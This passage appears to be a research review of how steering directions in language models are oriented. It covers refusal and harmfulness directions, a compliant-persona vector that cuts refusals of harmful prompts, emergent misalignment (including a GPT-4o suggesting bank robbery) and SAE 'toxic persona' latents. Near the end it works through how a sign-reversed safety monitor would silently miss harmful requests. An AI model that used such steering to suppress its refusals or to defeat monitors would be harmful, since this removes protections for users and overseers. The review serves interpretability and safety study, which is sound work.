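Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore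 took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. In a second test, each request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was supposed to answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

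The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction moved the answer away from "No", which a simple push towards refusing wouldn't do. The refusal direction may have made "No" more likely regardless of how the model classified the request, because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal. Asking whether the request is *safe*, so that "No" would mean "harmful", would help to check this.

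*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. At every layer, the cosine between the harm axis and the change in hidden state that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 in absolute value. If two directions are nearly perpendicular, knowing the sign of one barely helps determine the sign of the other. The model's later computation has to link judging a request harmful to declining it, and training can strengthen that link. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

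### Refusals that one direction doesn't capture

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 sets of such prompts. Most of the cosines between these vectors were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to zero. Yet adding any of the vectors had much the same effect. Adding larger multiples made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of vector mainly affected how it phrased the refusal.

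The shared effect is better evidence of a common orientation than the cosine similarities between the vectors. Most of the vectors subtract an average over the same pool of harmless prompts, and each average uses only 32 prompts. Any quirk of that pool therefore enters all of these vectors with the same sign, which tends to raise their cosine similarities.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed to both induce and suppress refusal. For safety refusals, they compared harmful with harmless prompts, and one dimension was enough in both models they tested. For refusals in general, they compared refusing and complying replies to the same harmless question, and even five dimensions didn't give reliable control.

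That failure may have causes other than the number of dimensions. The vectors from the general pairs were measured at the last token of a finished reply, so they may represent having refused rather than being about to refuse. In the Qwen model, suppressing refusal also made the text less coherent, which suggests that the five dimensions overlapped with more general abilities.

If refusal does need several dimensions, its orientation involves more than a choice between two poles. Even a plane contains a full circle of directions, and a whole range of them could count as "more refusal". Erasing the plane removes everything in it, so the effect is the same whichever vectors describe it. But adding refusal means choosing a strength and a sign for each vector. Five vectors have 32 combinations of signs, and only some of them may increase refusal.

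### A compliant persona

Whether a model refuses also depends on the persona it adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a vector for a compliant persona from the contrast between instructions to be compliant and instructions not to be. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals of harmful test prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the replies were then degenerate text rather than compliance. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

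The cosine between the compliance and refusal vectors was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen (angles of about 100° and 106°). It would be −1 if compliance were simply refusal with the sign reversed. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona doesn't work by directly cancelling the refusal direction. The cosines alone can't establish this, because a large push along the compliance vector still moves a hidden state against refusal. In Llama, a push of 10 units would move it 1.8 units against refusal.

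Their main evidence that persona acts downstream of refusal is that refusals return when they add the persona vector and then erase the component along it. In Llama, refusals returned to 96.8% when they erased the component at the same layer where they had added it. But erasing it there mathematically cancels the addition, so this result shows only that the model still refuses without its usual component along the persona vector. Erasing the component a little later gives better evidence, because the added vector has already passed through part of the network. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while erasing a random direction there left them at 1.6%.

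Erasing the component at an earlier layer had no effect, and could not have had one, because the addition came afterwards. The experiments therefore show that a persona vector can block refusal late in the network, but they provide less evidence about whether persona controls refusal in an unsteered model.

### What lies opposite a trait

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a general method for computing *persona vectors* for traits such as sycophancy, evil and a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the researcher collects a model's responses when it is instructed to show the trait and when it is instructed not to. The vector is the difference in means between the two sets of responses, with the trait as the positive pole.

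The second instruction determines what lies at the negative pole. For the sycophancy vector in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), that instruction encourages the model to be helpful, so the vector runs from ordinary helpfulness to sycophancy. Subtracting it from an already ordinary reply could make the model blunt or hostile, or have no recognisable effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions later work that avoids this problem by computing two vectors for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, one for each pole.

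Zhong and Li also computed separate vectors for four pairs of opposites, such as evil and nurturing or hostile and patient. Steering with the two vectors in a pair had roughly opposite effects on how hostile and how emotionally attuned the replies were. They note that nothing in the method forces the two vectors to agree, because they computed each independently. This is true only if the two vectors are based on different contrasts. If the instruction not to be evil is to be kind, and the instruction not to be nurturing is to be cruel, both vectors are computed from nearly the same two classes in opposite orders.

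Whether adding or subtracting a vector reduces a trait also depends on when it is applied. Subtracting it while the model generates text reduces the trait. *Preventative steering* adds it while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach the trait, and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of 3 along the trait's direction. If the vector supplies 2, the weights need to learn only a shift of 1, which is all that is left once the vector is removed. Subtracting 2 during training would make the weights learn a shift of 5.

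Real training is less tidy, but the results went in the expected direction in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), which tested sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models. Adding the vector during fine-tuning left all three with less of the trait than fine-tuning alone did. The hallucination vector had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests than on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while responses still scored 77.3% for hallucination.

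### Directions from emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice and then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

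Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they computed a difference-in-means vector by subtracting the mean activations for aligned replies from those for misaligned replies to the same 50 prompts. They then compared each copy with the original model on ten further prompts, before either had written a reply. At the layer they chose, each copy's activations were further towards the misaligned end of the vector than the original model's on every prompt.

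This comparison involves two signs with different origins. Labels on replies set one, and the order "fine-tuned minus original" set the other. Reversing the direction would make all the shifts negative, but fine-tuning would still have moved the model towards the misaligned replies. (They chose the layer partly because its shifts were large and consistent, so ten out of ten overstates the evidence somewhat. They also caution that the direction may encode differences in content or style.)

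Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They subtracted each latent's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards, and ranked the latents by the increase. They then steered with the top thousand and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, latent #10, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they call it the "toxic persona". Adding its dictionary vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

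A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examines the other end of the ranking, where the latents whose activation fell the most are numbered #-1, #-2 and so on. The minus sign marks a latent's place in the ranking and doesn't mean that the latent is negative or bad. Adding latent #-1, which is most active where the assistant's reply begins, brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Latent #-66, which responds to sad news, also reduced misalignment, so a latent for something unpleasant can improve a model's conduct.

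Many of these latents reduced misalignment when added but caused little of it when subtracted, whereas the toxic persona and similar latents caused misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted. OpenAI suggests that the first kind protects against misalignment and the second causes it. The second kind did produce misalignment in the original model, so the difference isn't just an artefact of the percentage scale. But the selection of latents may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers chose the persona latents partly for their ability to cause misalignment, and the assistant latents for their ability to reduce it.

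Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a score that doesn't depend on the sign of the vector at all. They estimate how much a latent contributed to a given reply as

−(g·d)((a − ā)·d),

where d is the latent's dictionary vector, a is the hidden state, ā is the average hidden state over many prompts, and g records how the model's error on that reply changes with each coordinate. If g·d = −2 and (a − ā)·d = 3, the score is 6. Reversing d changes these to 2 and −3, and the score is still 6.

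A high score therefore doesn't show whether to add or subtract the vector. With −2 and 3, the hidden state lies further along d than average, and adding d would make the reply more likely. With 2 and −3, it lies less far along d than average, and adding d would make the reply less likely. If the reply is misaligned, the first latent promoted it, while the second would have helped prevent it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steer with each latent to find out what it does. The strongest, which they call "provocative", increased both general misalignment and undesirable agreement with users' beliefs.

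The table summarises how the researchers built these directions.

| Direction | What set its sign | Main effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful minus harmless prompts | More refusals |
| Harmfulness | The same, at the end of the user's instruction | The model treats harmless requests as harmful |
| Compliant persona | Compliant minus non-compliant instructions | Fewer refusals |
| Emergent misalignment | Misaligned minus aligned replies | More misaligned replies |
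| Toxic persona latent | The sparse autoencoder's training | More misaligned replies |

### The toxic persona latent in four senses

Whether the toxic persona latent has an orientation depends on which of the four questions you ask. As with any latent, the signs of its vector's coordinates have no meaning of their own.

If the autoencoder has the usual non-negative activations, nobody chose the latent's positive pole by hand. Reversing the order "after minus before" would have moved the latent to near the bottom of the ranking without changing its vector.

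The texts at the two ends look different because the latent responds to one recognisable kind of speech. For the reasons given for cruelty and kindness, this difference doesn't show that the model represents anything at the other end, such as a saintly persona.

The vector's effect on the output is the best evidence that it has an intrinsic orientation, because adding it and subtracting it moved behaviour in opposite directions. The two tests were not exact opposites, though, because the researchers added the vector to the original model and subtracted it from the misaligned ones.

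### Which findings survive a reversal

If we replaced every vector v in these papers with −v and left the rest of the text unchanged, some findings would still be true as written, and others would need rewording.

| Published finding | After the reversal |
|---|---|
| Erasing the refusal direction stops refusals | Still true |
| One dimension is enough to suppress safety refusals | Still true |
| Refusing moves hidden states almost at right angles to the harm axis | Still true |
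| A latent's attribution score | Same number |
| The compliant persona and refusal vectors have a cosine of −0.18 | Still true, but 0.18 if we reversed only one of them |
| Adding the refusal direction causes refusals | "Adding" becomes "subtracting" |
| Fine-tuning moved the models along the misalignment direction | "Along" becomes "against" |
| Assistant latents reduce misalignment when added but cause little when subtracted | "Added" and "subtracted" swap, but the stronger effect still leads to better conduct |

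The first two rows hold because erasing v also erases −v. Joad and colleagues write the operation as x − (x·r)r, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Since r appears twice in (x·r)r, its sign cancels. The formula for adding the direction, x + αr, contains r only once, so its sign affects the result.

### Is the sign only a name?

Within a single model, either sign works as long as researchers record which end of the vector is which and everyone who uses it knows this. Problems arise when someone transfers the vector without knowing its sign, or when the model's coordinates have changed and the vector's haven't.

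Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and flags every one above zero. On the original model, it flags 18 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones. With the sign reversed, it flags the other 933, of which 2 are harmful. A safety team would probably notice so many alarms. But if the team can review only 67 requests and the monitor forwards the 67 with the highest scores, the number of alarms looks normal. The reversed monitor forwards the requests that seem least harmful, and probably misses all 20 harmful ones.

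A steering rule with the wrong sign does the opposite of what was intended, as with the half-turned model at the start. A rule with the right sign can do the same if someone confuses the kinds of harm. Subtracting a direction that represents a harmful persona is sensible, but subtracting one that represents the harmfulness of requests would make a model treat dangerous requests as harmless.

A vector that detects a concept correctly can still have the wrong sign for steering. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads in three models, using five concepts that included refusal and truthfulness. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97 as a probe, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. They found such inverted vectors for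 every combination of model and concept, but they searched for them deliberately, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

Sadeghi and Becker saw no reversal of this kind in their six tests, but they steered whole hidden states rather than single heads. Reversal in single heads matters because a common method picks the heads that detect a concept best and pushes them all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues predicted which heads were inverted by pushing each one and checking whether later heads then detected more or less of the concept. This method required no text generation and gave the right sign for 82% of the 90 vectors they had selected. Reversing the push on heads that seemed inverted improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by up to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

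A monitor and a steering rule therefore need separate checks. Labelled texts can show whether a monitor's scores rise with harm in the new model, but testing a steering rule requires steering the model and measuring its behaviour. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports such a test, using a rotation to map a refusal direction from a transformer to a model without attention. Adding and removing the mapped direction still controlled refusal in the second model.

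One measure of behaviour may not be enough either. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against sycophancy in Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance fell from 67% to 61% on one benchmark and rose from 42% to 59% on another. The vector had the correct sign for reducing sycophancy, but its effect on harmful compliance depended on the benchmark.
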